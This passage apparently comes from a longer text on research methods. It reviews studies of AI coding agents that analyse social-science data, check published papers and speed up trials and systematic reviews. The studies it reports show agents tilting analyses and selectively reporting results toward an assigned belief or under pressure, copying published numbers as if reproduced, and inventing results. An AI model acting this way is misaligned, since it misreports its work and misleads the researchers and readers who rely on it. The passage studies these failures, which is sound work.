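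The split was much sharper in statistical significance. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant. The average gap in z-statistics was 5.7 between the two groups of agents and 0.6 between the two groups of human teams. Someone who read only the agents' reports would think the evidence was strong and contradictory.

A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

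### Exploration and selection

An assigned belief can change which analyses an agent runs (exploration) and which of those it reports (selection). Studies of human researchers can rarely separate the two effects, because researchers seldom keep a record of everything they tried. Miao and colleagues could separate them because they had all 100 specifications from each run.

In the first round, the two sides' average results were nearly identical on all four questions. The averages moved apart over the next nine rounds, and the specification an agent finally chose gave a result further towards its assigned belief than its tenth-round average. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

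In the immigration runs, analyses based on the share of residents born abroad tended to find that immigration lowers support for welfare, while those based on migration flows tended to find the opposite. Agents with pro-immigration views had about twice the odds of using migration flows. In one case, two agents saw almost the same small negative result from a simple model. The agent with anti-immigration views recorded it as a consistent pattern. The other attributed it to unrelated differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. Adjusting for such differences is often sensible, but doing so only after an unwelcome result is an example of the forking paths described earlier.

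Engzell's objection to the human study applies here too. Asking whether attitudes differ in countries with more foreign-born residents is different from asking whether they differ when more people are arriving, so two opposite answers may both be right. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because it persisted when Miao and colleagues made every agent use the same measure of immigration and the same measure of support.

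### What reviewers could tell from a report

Miao and colleagues asked a different AI agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.4, to check the 160 analyses for errors serious enough to make a result untrustworthy. Codex passed 137 of them (86%). People with doctoral-level statistical training then judged a random sample of 40, with three reviewers for each analysis. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

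These pass rates do not mean that the analyses were good. Another agent had already checked each one and repaired its statistical tests where necessary. The reviewers saw a structured summary of one specification and nothing about the 99 others. They were told to pass anything a competent researcher could defend, and not to fail an analysis for weaknesses in the data that any analysis would share. The test shows that reviewers cannot detect selection from the amount of detail a typical article gives.

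It also gives little reason to trust the AI reviewer on individual papers. The AI's verdict matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), but unrelated verdicts would match about as often if the AI also passed about 86% of this sample. The human reviewers did not agree closely with one another either.

### The m-value

A p-value takes the chosen analysis for granted and asks how often chance would produce such a result. Miao and colleagues propose a companion measure, the m-value, which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. It is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one:

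m = 2 × the smaller of (share of plausible analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

Doubling the share puts m on the same scale as a two-sided p-value. Suppose there are 200 plausible ways to analyse the tutoring study, and only four of them give a gain of at least the reported 3 points. That share is 2%, so m is 0.04. The p-value could still be 0.005. Chance alone would then be unlikely to produce a gain that large under the reported analysis, but most other analyses would have found a smaller gain.

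The answer depends on which analyses count as plausible. Suppose 120 of the 200 leave out pupils who changed schools, and a statistician rejects all 120 for that reason. If none of them gave a gain of 3 points or more, four of the remaining 80 did, and m rises to 0.10 even though the data and the reported result haven't changed.

Miao and colleagues leave this decision to AI. For the immigration question, they pooled every specification from 60 runs, split equally among agents with anti-immigration views, pro-immigration views and no stated view. An AI reviewer then removed those it judged seriously flawed. This left 4,392 specifications and cost about $100. When they rebuilt the collection with Codex and GPT-5.4, 93% of the human results fell on the same side of the 0.05 threshold as before.

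That agreement is reassuring about the choice of model, but the models may share tendencies that people do not. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices that Claude Code and Codex, running newer models, made on this same question with those of human teams. The two agents' analyses resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams' analyses.

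In the main result, 13.5% of the human teams' analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the agents' analyses. Among statistically significant human results, the share was 40%. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used kinds of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only because the agents worked differently. The 42 teams also reported 897 results, about 21 each, rather than one preferred result per team.

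A result with a low m-value is unusual but may still be correct. If most analysts of the asylum data had averaged temperatures by Greenwich time, the one who correctly used local time might have looked like the outlier. A high m-value doesn't guarantee that a result is right, because every plausible analysis of a survey can share the same confounding.

### Stated beliefs and explicit pressure

Agents were harder to sway in other experiments. Samuel Asher and co-authors ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex for *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026). According to Miao and colleagues' summary, indicating the desired direction of the result changed the agents' estimates only modestly, but some explicit prompts led them to inflate their results.

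Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Their three datasets covered red cards in football, a trial of AI help for programmers, and American voters' news habits. They specified in advance what each agent should estimate, then varied the prompt in five steps, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for supporting results.

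Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, running each agent 20 times per prompt. The first prompt did not steer the agents, and their results were close to those of the human teams. In 2 of 20 runs, Claude Code concluded that immigration lowers support for social policy. Codex reached that conclusion in 3 of 20 runs, as did 8 of 72 human teams. In the second prompt, the researchers assigned the agent an anti-immigration view. In the third, they told it to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

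| Experiment | Effect of a stated belief or preference | Effect of explicit pressure to find support |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Reported estimates split by 72% of the human gap | Not tested |
| Asher and co-authors | Modest | Some prompts produced inflated estimates |
| Bertran and colleagues | Modest | Support for the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points higher than with the most sceptical prompt |
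| Alizadeh and colleagues | No detectable change in average estimates or conclusions | Claude Code concluded in favour in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex rose from 3 to 5 |

Claude Code's verdict changed, but its estimates changed little. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Code did change how it drew conclusions. Without steering, 10 of its 20 reports cited a rule fixed in advance, such as requiring four of the six outcomes to show a significant fall, while only 2 did under pressure. Claude Code was following its instructions, but someone who read only the conclusion would not know what those instructions were.

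### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, so their average could not show whether an agent favoured one of them at the end. Miao and colleagues compared the single results that agents chose to report. The teams also tested different contrasts. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which should produce a smaller difference than Miao and colleagues' comparison of two opposing beliefs.

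This cannot be the full explanation, because in Miao and colleagues' experiment the two sides had already diverged before the agents made their final choice. The prompts probably matter too. Miao and colleagues instructed agents to approach the analysis from the assigned perspective, to recall that perspective at the start of every round, and to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief only once, at the beginning.

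The two experiments agree better if only the first round of Miao and colleagues' experiment is compared, because their agents showed almost no gap then either. A stated belief may influence an agent little on its first attempt and more on its tenth, after it has seen nine sets of results and had nine reminders. That would fit both sets of findings, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

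Explicit pressure had clearer effects than belief in the experiments that tested both, although it had little effect on Codex with GPT-5.5. A researcher with strong opinions may therefore get a fairly neutral answer by asking a neutral question, but the answer may be less neutral if the researcher asks for supporting evidence or repeatedly tells the agent to refine the analysis.

It is unclear whether better models will resist pressure more. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested 14 models on simulated data about hospital mergers and prices. They created the data, so they knew the correct answer, whereas nobody knows it for immigration and welfare. The models most likely to get it right under a neutral prompt were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most when the prompt included a hint about the desired result. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that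 can find more ways to analyse the data also has more ways to reach the answer the user seems to want. However, they used a single task, and the newer models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested on a different task did not respond to a stated belief.

### Preregistration, logs and full distributions

Preregistering an analysis plan before collecting data, as investigators do in clinical trials, limits both exploration and selection. With a public dataset, nobody else can tell whether a researcher wrote the plan before analyzing the data. At $1.68 a run, a researcher could have 20 agents try 2,000 specifications for about $34, then register the one with the best result. A data archive could prevent this by withholding part of a survey until researchers had registered their plans, but researchers would have to wait longer.

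The plan also needs a rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. Without steering, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment included such a rule, and none of Codex's did. Claude Code was easiest to influence when it drew a conclusion from the estimates, and a plan that lists every regression but not what would count as support leaves that step unspecified.

Logging is easier with agents than with people, since software can save every specification, result and stated reason as the agent works. A checker can see more in a full record than in a summary. Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read complete transcripts. It rejected about 22% of runs when the prompt was neutral or only described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and more than half when the prompt pushed the agent to support the hypothesis. Its reasons included invented results and estimates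 of the wrong quantity, so the rejection rate does not measure p-hacking specifically. Among the runs it passed, the prompt still affected the conclusions.

Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish their prompts alongside their data and code, which would expose any instruction to find support for a hypothesis. But a researcher can run ten sessions and publish the prompt and log from only one. A log is better evidence if somebody else keeps it, such as the archive that supplies the data. Even a complete log helps readers correct only for selection among the analyses the agent ran. If the agent spent its 100 attempts on analyses likely to favour one side, the full set will still be skewed towards that side.

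Researchers can also publish the results of all the plausible analyses together. Hoffmann, Schönbrodt and colleagues describe several established ways of doing this in *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* (2021). One is the specification curve, which lines up the estimates from smallest to largest and shows the choices behind each. Making one used to take a lot of work, and it covered only the alternatives that its author had thought of. Agents can now produce thousands of specifications with little effort, and agents given opposing instructions can try analyses that a single analyst would miss.

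Readers may mistake the share of negative estimates in the curve for the probability that the effect is negative. In Miao and colleagues' collection, 71% of the specifications gave a negative estimate, but this does not make it 71% likely that immigration lowers support for welfare, because an agent could raise the percentage by running more variations of one poor analysis. The curve is more useful for showing which choices affect the result. Here the result depends heavily on how researchers measure immigration, and they can debate which measure suits the question without running another regression.

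### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers also use language models to produce data, for instance to label thousands of food diaries by whether the writer ate less. They can p-hack by rewording the prompt until the labels give the result they want. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection, because researchers can try out prompts on the model before they register.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests registering an analysis before the model that will run it is released. Researchers choose the prompt and settings using current models, then register them with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the real analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. This is meant to limit p-hacking, since a prompt tuned to exploit the quirks of one model may not work on the next.

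Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the truth. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, though presumably none were. In the other, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days, though the second day was no more likely than the first to be lower in calories. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if it shifted the result by at least 3 percentage points in the desired direction. Hacks that worked on one model failed on the next in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. They also registered a test in March 2026. Of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible new model.

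The figure for the food diaries may overstate how well the method works. With 100 pairs of days, a combination needed only 53 answers in the wanted direction to count as a hack. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, and would then miss it on the next attempt about 69% of the time. Some of the blocked hacks may therefore have been chance results that did not repeat, although the protocol would still have kept those false results from being confirmed.

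Waiting for a new AI model will not correct a selective choice among regressions. If an agent tries 100 specifications on a public survey and a researcher picks a favourable one, the same code run on the same data will give the same estimate, whichever model runs it.

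## AI agents as checkers of published research

An AI agent that can run a hundred analyses of a survey can also check someone else's published analysis. Rerunning the original code is the easiest check, because the code records every decision the researchers made. Replication is the hardest, because the agent must first find or collect new data.

| Task, from easiest to hardest | What the checker starts with | What it can reveal |
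|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code | Data and code | Published numbers that the code does not produce |
| Rebuild the analysis | Data and the article's account of the method | Steps that the article omits or misdescribes |
| Find errors | The article, and ideally its data and code | Mistakes in the code, the numbers or the reasoning |
| Judge the design | The article and knowledge of the field | Confounding, poor measures and overstated conclusions |
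| Replicate with new data | The claim | Whether the effect appears outside the original sample |

### Human teams with and without ChatGPT

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams, held at seven events in 2024. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT however they liked, and the rest were AI-led. The AI-led teams could not read the article, data or code themselves. They uploaded the files to ChatGPT, followed its guidance and ran only the code it gave them.

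Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a leading journal, look for coding errors, and run up to two new robustness checks. The organisers had already reproduced the results and knew of undisclosed coding errors in the papers.

| | Humans alone | Humans with AI help | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
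| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could change the result, such as a wrongly defined variable. The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many of these as the human-only teams. They were also no faster, although members said in group interviews that ChatGPT had sped up their work. The assisted teams may have found fewer errors because people read code less closely when a chatbot is reading it too. But the assisted teams that sent ChatGPT more prompts tended to find more errors, although there were too few teams to be sure of the pattern.

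These figures are an early baseline, because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. When ChatGPT could not run an analysis, people had to run its code on their own computers and tell it what went wrong. Current agents open the files, run the code and fix faults themselves.

### Rerunning the authors' code

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two such agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Each agent received a paper's data and code, with titles and names removed, and had to report a particular result, such as one coefficient. The researchers ran the code three times themselves and kept only results that came out the same each time. They also included ten tasks with missing data or code, where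 the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of papers, and Codex did so for 36%. These shares are lower because each paper had about four tasks, and a single wrong answer failed the whole paper. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of tasks, often because a software package was missing or the code pointed to a folder on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed these problems every time.

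This is a large improvement. In 2024, the best agent on an older test, CORE-Bench, ran GPT-4o and scored 19% on the hardest level, which also covered computer science and medicine. The two newer agents scored 100% on the social science part of that test when they could see titles and authors. When the researchers hid these, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%, so the perfect scores probably came partly from recognising the papers.

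The ten impossible tasks tested whether an agent would report that it could not reproduce a result. The researchers first gave the agents only the data and code, then added the published article, and finally added a prompt telling the agents to try other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the published ones.

| What the agent received | Claude Code: correct on impossible tasks | Codex: correct on impossible tasks |
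|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the article | 63% | 90% |
| Data, code, the article and the prompt | 70% | 60% |

When they failed, the agents took numbers from the article and presented them as results. Seeing the article caused Claude Code's failures, and the prompt made no clear difference. For Codex, the prompt seems to have mattered more. Each percentage comes from only 30 answers (ten tasks, three runs each), so the differences are rough estimates.

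The same prompt raised Codex's overall accuracy from 65% with the article alone to 74%, and Codex almost never gave up. A journal that asks an agent to confirm a paper's results may therefore get more finished reproductions, some of them for results that nobody could have reproduced. Hiding the published results from the agent would prevent it from copying them.

### Rebuilding the analysis from the article

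An agent that has a paper's code can rerun it without understanding the paper. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) withheld the code. The study used 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classed as fully reproducible. One language model read each paper and wrote a description of its methods that left out the results. The agent received this description, the data and a copy of the paper's tables with every number blanked out, and had to write new code to fill in the numbers. Software then compared the new tables with the originals, cell by cell.

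The best performer was GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, open-source software that lets a model read files and run code. It produced 81% of the coefficients. Of those, 91% had the same sign as the original, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". It therefore got the sign right for about three-quarters of all the coefficients.

More than 80% of the coefficients it produced also fell inside the original 95% confidence interval, but that test is easy to pass. The published gain in the tutoring example is 3 points, and any answer between about 0.9 and 5.1 would pass, although the same analysis of the same data should give exactly 3. The best systems reproduced just over a fifth of tables almost exactly, with the average cell within about 2% of the published number.

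A mismatch does not show who made the mistake, so Kohler and colleagues had another AI agent compare the article, the original code and the new code to find where they diverged. It traced more than three-quarters of the mismatches to a specific source. The most common source was the article, which had left out or misdescribed something the original code did. The agents' mistakes came second, and for the strongest agents they were a fairly small part of the total.

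In one paper, for example, the data recorded political parties as numbers, and the article did not say which number meant the Democrats. Claude Code assumed 100, which caused a mismatch. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. The number of mismatches blamed on articles therefore depends partly on how well an agent guesses. An AI also judged what caused each mismatch, so the proportions are approximate.

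An agent can also get different results when it checks the same paper again. When the researchers ran two agents three times on 20 papers, the overall grade for most tables hardly changed, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. A single failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence against a paper.

The task remains hard for newer models. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data, the article and one claim from each of 180 SCORE studies, and told them to write their own analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. It reached the published conclusion in 80% of these, but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect in only 24%. The corresponding figures were 81% and 34% for GPT-5.5, and 83% and 31% for the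 open-weight model GLM-5.1. For some studies, the original data were unavailable and the agents used data from a replication, so an exact match was unlikely.

People had already reanalysed 82 of these studies for SCORE's robustness project. On this subset, Opus 4.7 agreed with the published conclusion 95% of the time and the human analysts 83%. This does not mean the AI was more accurate, because it knew the claim and had read the paper, while the people were free to choose their own analysis. The AI's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only at 0.11 with those of the human analysts.

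Opus 4.7 matched the published effect about as often when it saw the paper without its methods section, or only the abstract. Either the claim and the data were usually enough to suggest an analysis, or knowing the expected answer influenced the agent's choices. If the second explanation is right, the agent's agreement with a paper is weak evidence that the paper is sound. But prompts that encouraged a supportive or a sceptical test changed the rate of close matches by only 4 percentage points, so the agent was at least not easy to steer.

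### Finding errors

A checker also has to find mistakes that would recur if the analysis were rerun. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published papers about AI. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers. Researchers examined all of them, confirmed 263 (83%), and considered 86 of those substantive. The 53 remaining flags were false, nearly one per paper.

Confirmed flags do not measure how many mistakes a checker missed, so the researchers planted 90 mistakes in papers. The checker found 60% of them, doing better on formulas (67%) than on text (56%). *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) is a larger test of the same kind, in which language models insert errors that undermine a paper's key claims. Researchers know where the planted errors are, but these may be easier to spot than errors that authors and reviewers have overlooked.

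Detection also depends heavily on the kind of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 145 verified errors. Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of invalid statistical claims and wrong p-values, but only 36% of numbers that contradicted each other. Neither model caught any of the cases in which a paper reported a trend in the wrong direction. Asking Pixtral-Large to verify a paper instead of giving an ordinary review raised its overall detection rate from under 20% to 25%. Newer models would probably do better, but an average score could still hide a type of error that a checker always misses.

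### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate checker can raise more false alarms than true ones when serious errors are rare. Suppose that 5% of papers contain a serious error, and that a checker catches 80% of those papers but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 papers, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
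| No serious error | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are right, by the same arithmetic as for positive predictive value. For half of the flags to be right, the checker would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%. The 83% in *To Err Is Human* does not contradict this, because it is based on individual flags, most of them for minor mistakes. A paper with a wrong cross-reference can still reach the right conclusion.

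The checker is still useful for deciding which papers people should check. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study from a leading economics journal. At that price, having people check all 1,000 papers would cost $365,000, compared with about $49,000 for only the 135 flagged ones. The editor would miss ten papers with serious errors, but an unflagged paper would have only a 1.2% chance of containing a serious error, compared with 5% before the check.

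If the editor forwards every flag without checking it, the authors do the extra work instead. There is little evidence on how long this takes them, but if answering a flag took two working days, answering the 95 wrong ones would take 190. Authors may have to reopen files they last used years ago, and a public accusation can harm their reputation before they have replied.

Some models flag far more than 10% of papers. Thelwall also used the three models from his retraction study to check whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every article, and GPT OSS 120B flagged more than 90% of articles in six of the journals. Many of the flagged errors may have been trivial. But if 5% of papers were flawed and a checker flagged 90% of sound and flawed papers alike, only 5% of its flags would be right, the same as picking papers at random.

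A second check can remove many false alarms. If another checker with the same error rates examined the 135 flagged papers, it would flag about 32 of the flawed ones and 10 of the sound ones, so about three-quarters of the papers flagged twice would be flawed. This works only if the two checkers make different mistakes, and two language models may misread the same passage in the same way.

### Judging the design

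A peer reviewer has to decide whether a study could answer its question even if its code and numbers contain no mistakes. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, one at a time. The papers came from *Nature* and related journals and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents saw the same manuscripts as the human reviewers, along with any submitted code.

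The scientists judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct and clearly stated, 84% of Claude's and 82% of Gemini's. The figure was 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. Two scientists rating the same criticism disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, so some criticisms counted as wrong may have been right.

The AI reviewers made up for their mistakes by raising more important points. On average, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer. The comparison may favour the AI reviewers, because the prompt limited them to five criticisms per paper. The human reviewers had no limit, and anyone who also listed typing errors would have a lower share of significant points.

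The limit also reduces the number of wrong criticisms authors have to answer. At about four criticisms per review, GPT-5.2 made a little over one wrong criticism for every two papers. If a journal used all three AI reviewers, authors would have to answer about two wrong criticisms per paper. The scientists traced most of the wrong criticisms to three weaknesses: not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long files, and treating minor issues as serious.

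About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human reviewer had mentioned, and 82% of those were correct. One AI reviewer can therefore add to a human panel. Additional AI reviewers contribute less because they tend to repeat each other. By the study's measure, the overlap between two AI reviewers' criticisms was 21%, compared with 3% for two people. This overlap is also a reason to doubt that a second AI check would remove as many false alarms as the calculation above suggests.

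These results may not apply to economics or social science, which the study did not cover. All 82 papers were later published in selective journals, so the results also do not show how well AI reviewers would detect a worthless study. Newer models still have much room to improve. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 41% and 51% on an automated test that Kim and colleagues built from the scientists' ratings.

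### Replicating with new data

A result can reproduce exactly and still be false. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, a perfect agent with all the data and code would reproduce all 125 significant findings, including the 45 that were due to chance. An error checker might find nothing wrong with those 45, because the researchers could have done everything correctly. A reviewer who thought a finding implausible would still need new data to test it.

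*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a replication an agent can do. It used 39 SCORE studies that people had already replicated, 20 of them successfully. The agent first extracted the details of the claim from the original paper and searched the web for suitable new data. It then received the human team's data regardless of what it had found, so that a failed search would not affect the later stages. It wrote an analysis plan, ran the analysis and decided whether the claim had replicated.

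The agents were worst at finding data. The researchers tested this on 19 studies whose human teams had found their data online. For 12 of them, GPT-5 found at least one of the sources the human team had used, but it found all of the sources for only three. On average, about 7% of the links it returned led to a source on the human team's list. Some of the other links may have led to usable data, since a claim can often be tested with more than one dataset.

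GPT-5 was much better at running the analysis, scoring 95 out of 100 for execution when it had both the data and the human team's code. Even then, it agreed with the team on whether the claim had replicated in only 30 of the 39 cases (77%). The older models o3 and GPT-4o agreed in 26 and 24 cases. An agent that always answered "replicated" would have agreed in 20. Some mistakes arose when an agent translated the code into another programming language and did not detect that this had changed the numbers. GPT-5 agreed less often when it had to write the code itself.

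These models are all older than the agents that did well on SocSci-Repro-Bench, and newer ones may search and interpret results better. But 19 of the 39 studies were experiments, and the agent could analyse them only because the human teams had already recruited new participants and collected the data.

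## Which delays AI can shorten

Collecting data is only part of the wait for evidence, and AI might shorten some of the other parts. For a clinical trial, the wait has six stages: design, approval, recruitment, follow-up, analysis and synthesis (combining the results with those of other trials).

### Why follow-up limits the savings

Suppose a trial takes six years from the first draft of the protocol to an updated review of the evidence, and three of those years are follow-up.

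| Stage | Months now | Months if AI halves every stage except follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | 3 |
| Approval | 6 | 3 |
| Recruitment | 12 | 6 |
| Follow-up | 36 | 36 |
| Analysis | 6 | 3 |
| Synthesis | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 72 (six years) | 54 (four and a half years) |

Halving five of the six stages shortens the trial by only a quarter. Even if those five stages took no time, the trial would still last three years. AI could save a larger share of the time in a trial whose patients recover or die within a month, as most did in RECOVERY, but almost none of the wait to learn whether a programme for five-year-olds raises adult earnings.

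Some tools already help with trial design. The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes AutoTrial, which uses language models to draft the rules on who may join a trial. Another tool, Trial Pathfinder, uses health records to estimate how looser rules would affect a trial's results. Looser rules might save more time in recruitment than in design, because more patients would qualify.

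Approval depends mostly on committees and hospital contracts. The RECOVERY trial got through this stage within days without AI. Officials were willing to hurry during a pandemic, which suggests that much of the usual delay is a matter of priorities.

An AI agent can run a trial's statistical analysis in minutes, but other steps take longer. Before the analysis, investigators have to trace missing patients and settle unclear causes of death. In the AIDS trials that Ioannidis studied, researchers then typically took 1.4 years to submit a paper. AI could speed up the writing, but it would not make investigators more eager to publish a disappointing result.

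### Finding patients for trials

Recruitment is slow partly because staff have to read patients' records one by one. *Translating evidence into practice*, a paper on screening patients for trials, explains that details such as symptoms are often in doctors' notes, where an ordinary database search can't find them. Only about 7% of adults with cancer join a treatment study.

Language models can read patient notes and match patients to clinical trials. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that one such system, TrialGPT, kept more than 90% of the relevant trials while cutting the list to less than 6% of its original length. If a registry held 10,000 trials and 20 of them suited a patient, a doctor would have fewer than 600 left to consider, including about 18 of the 20. That saves reading time, but it doesn't show that anyone joins a trial sooner.

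In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2025, Ozan Unlu and co-authors randomly divided about 4,500 possible candidates for a heart failure trial into two groups. Staff screened one group by hand and the other with a tool that used GPT-4 to read the records. They enrolled 35 patients from the AI-assisted group and 19 from the other. This is good evidence that AI can speed up recruitment, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because so few patients enrolled, and the experiment covered only one trial in one American hospital system.

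Many newer tools are at a much earlier stage. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a system that tries to determine whether patients are eligible for early cancer trials when their records are missing information. Kern tested it on invented cases. Even with a perfect tool, a trial may have too few eligible patients, and some of them may decline to take part.

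### Systematic reviews in days

AI has been shown to save the most time in the last stage, synthesis. A systematic review usually takes more than a year, because people have to screen thousands of search results and copy data from every relevant study. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) presents otto-SR, which does both jobs. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction, according to the UBC Wiki.

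Cao and his co-authors compared otto-SR with the usual method, in which two people work on each review. On 32,357 search results from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, while the human pairs kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. On 4,495 pieces of data from seven reviews, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and people were right 79.7% of the time.

The system then repeated and updated 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical evidence. It went through 146,276 search results in two days, which its developers equate to about 12 years of work for one person. A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have been newer than those reviews. In the typical review,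 the system did not wrongly exclude any studies.

After two people had verified the system's output, these additions made the pooled effect statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in a third.

People still have a lot to verify. If otto-SR kept 2.1% of irrelevant search results, as it did in the first test, it would keep about 3,070 across the Cochrane reviews, or 27 for every eligible study. Human screeners would keep nearly as many. Reviewers normally remove these results by reading the full papers.

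The developers ran these tests themselves, and results for other tools vary. An open-source system that used OpenAI's o3 extracted data from newer material with about 75% accuracy. Models from 2024 did very well at screening abstracts from 23 Cochrane reviews. The best combination of model and prompt found every relevant study in a sample of 800, while the best human result was 77.5%.

A fast review could shorten the time doctors spend relying on an outdated summary of existing evidence. But it can only combine trials that are already finished and published, and it may pool invented trials with sound ones unless someone takes the time to check each trial for signs of fabrication.

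### Imitating a trial with health records

Researchers can use health records to avoid waiting for follow-up, because the outcomes have already happened. They write the protocol for a trial they would like to run, search the records for patients who would have qualified, and compare those who started one treatment with those who started another. Each patient's follow-up begins on the day the treatment starts, as it would in a trial. Because the treatments weren't assigned at random, the researchers have to adjust for differences between the groups, such as age and earlier illness.

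These imitations can agree well with real trials. For RCT-DUPLICATE, Shirley Wang and co-authors (2023) imitated 32 trials using American insurance claims. The correlation between the imitated and actual results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the half of the trials whose design they could copy closely, and 0.53 for the rest. Agreement tends to be better when a trial compares similar drugs and when insurers reliably record the outcome, as they do for heart attacks. Placebo-controlled trials are harder to imitate because no patient is prescribed a placebo, and people who take no drug often differ from those who do.

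Careful design can also explain why some past studies reached different results. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and co-authors reanalysed data from an observational study of nurses as if it were a trial of hormone therapy. They concluded that its results on heart disease differed from those of the Women's Health Initiative largely because the women in the two studies differed in how long ago they had gone through menopause and how long researchers had followed them.

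Language models could improve imitations of trials by extracting details that claims data leave out, such as a doctor's note that a patient is frail, but they cannot recover a difference between patients that nobody wrote down. Records also contain no data on a drug that no patient has taken, so an imitation cannot replace the first trial of a new treatment.

It could have helped with encainide and flecainide, which were widely used before CAST. But the patients who took them already had a higher risk of dying, so researchers who found more deaths among users would have struggled to tell whether the drugs were the cause.

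### Forecasting which findings will replicate

If no suitable records exist, researchers can try to predict what a test would find. SCORE asked people to forecast replications. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets that paid out according to the result, so prices worked as forecasts. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim before giving their estimates.

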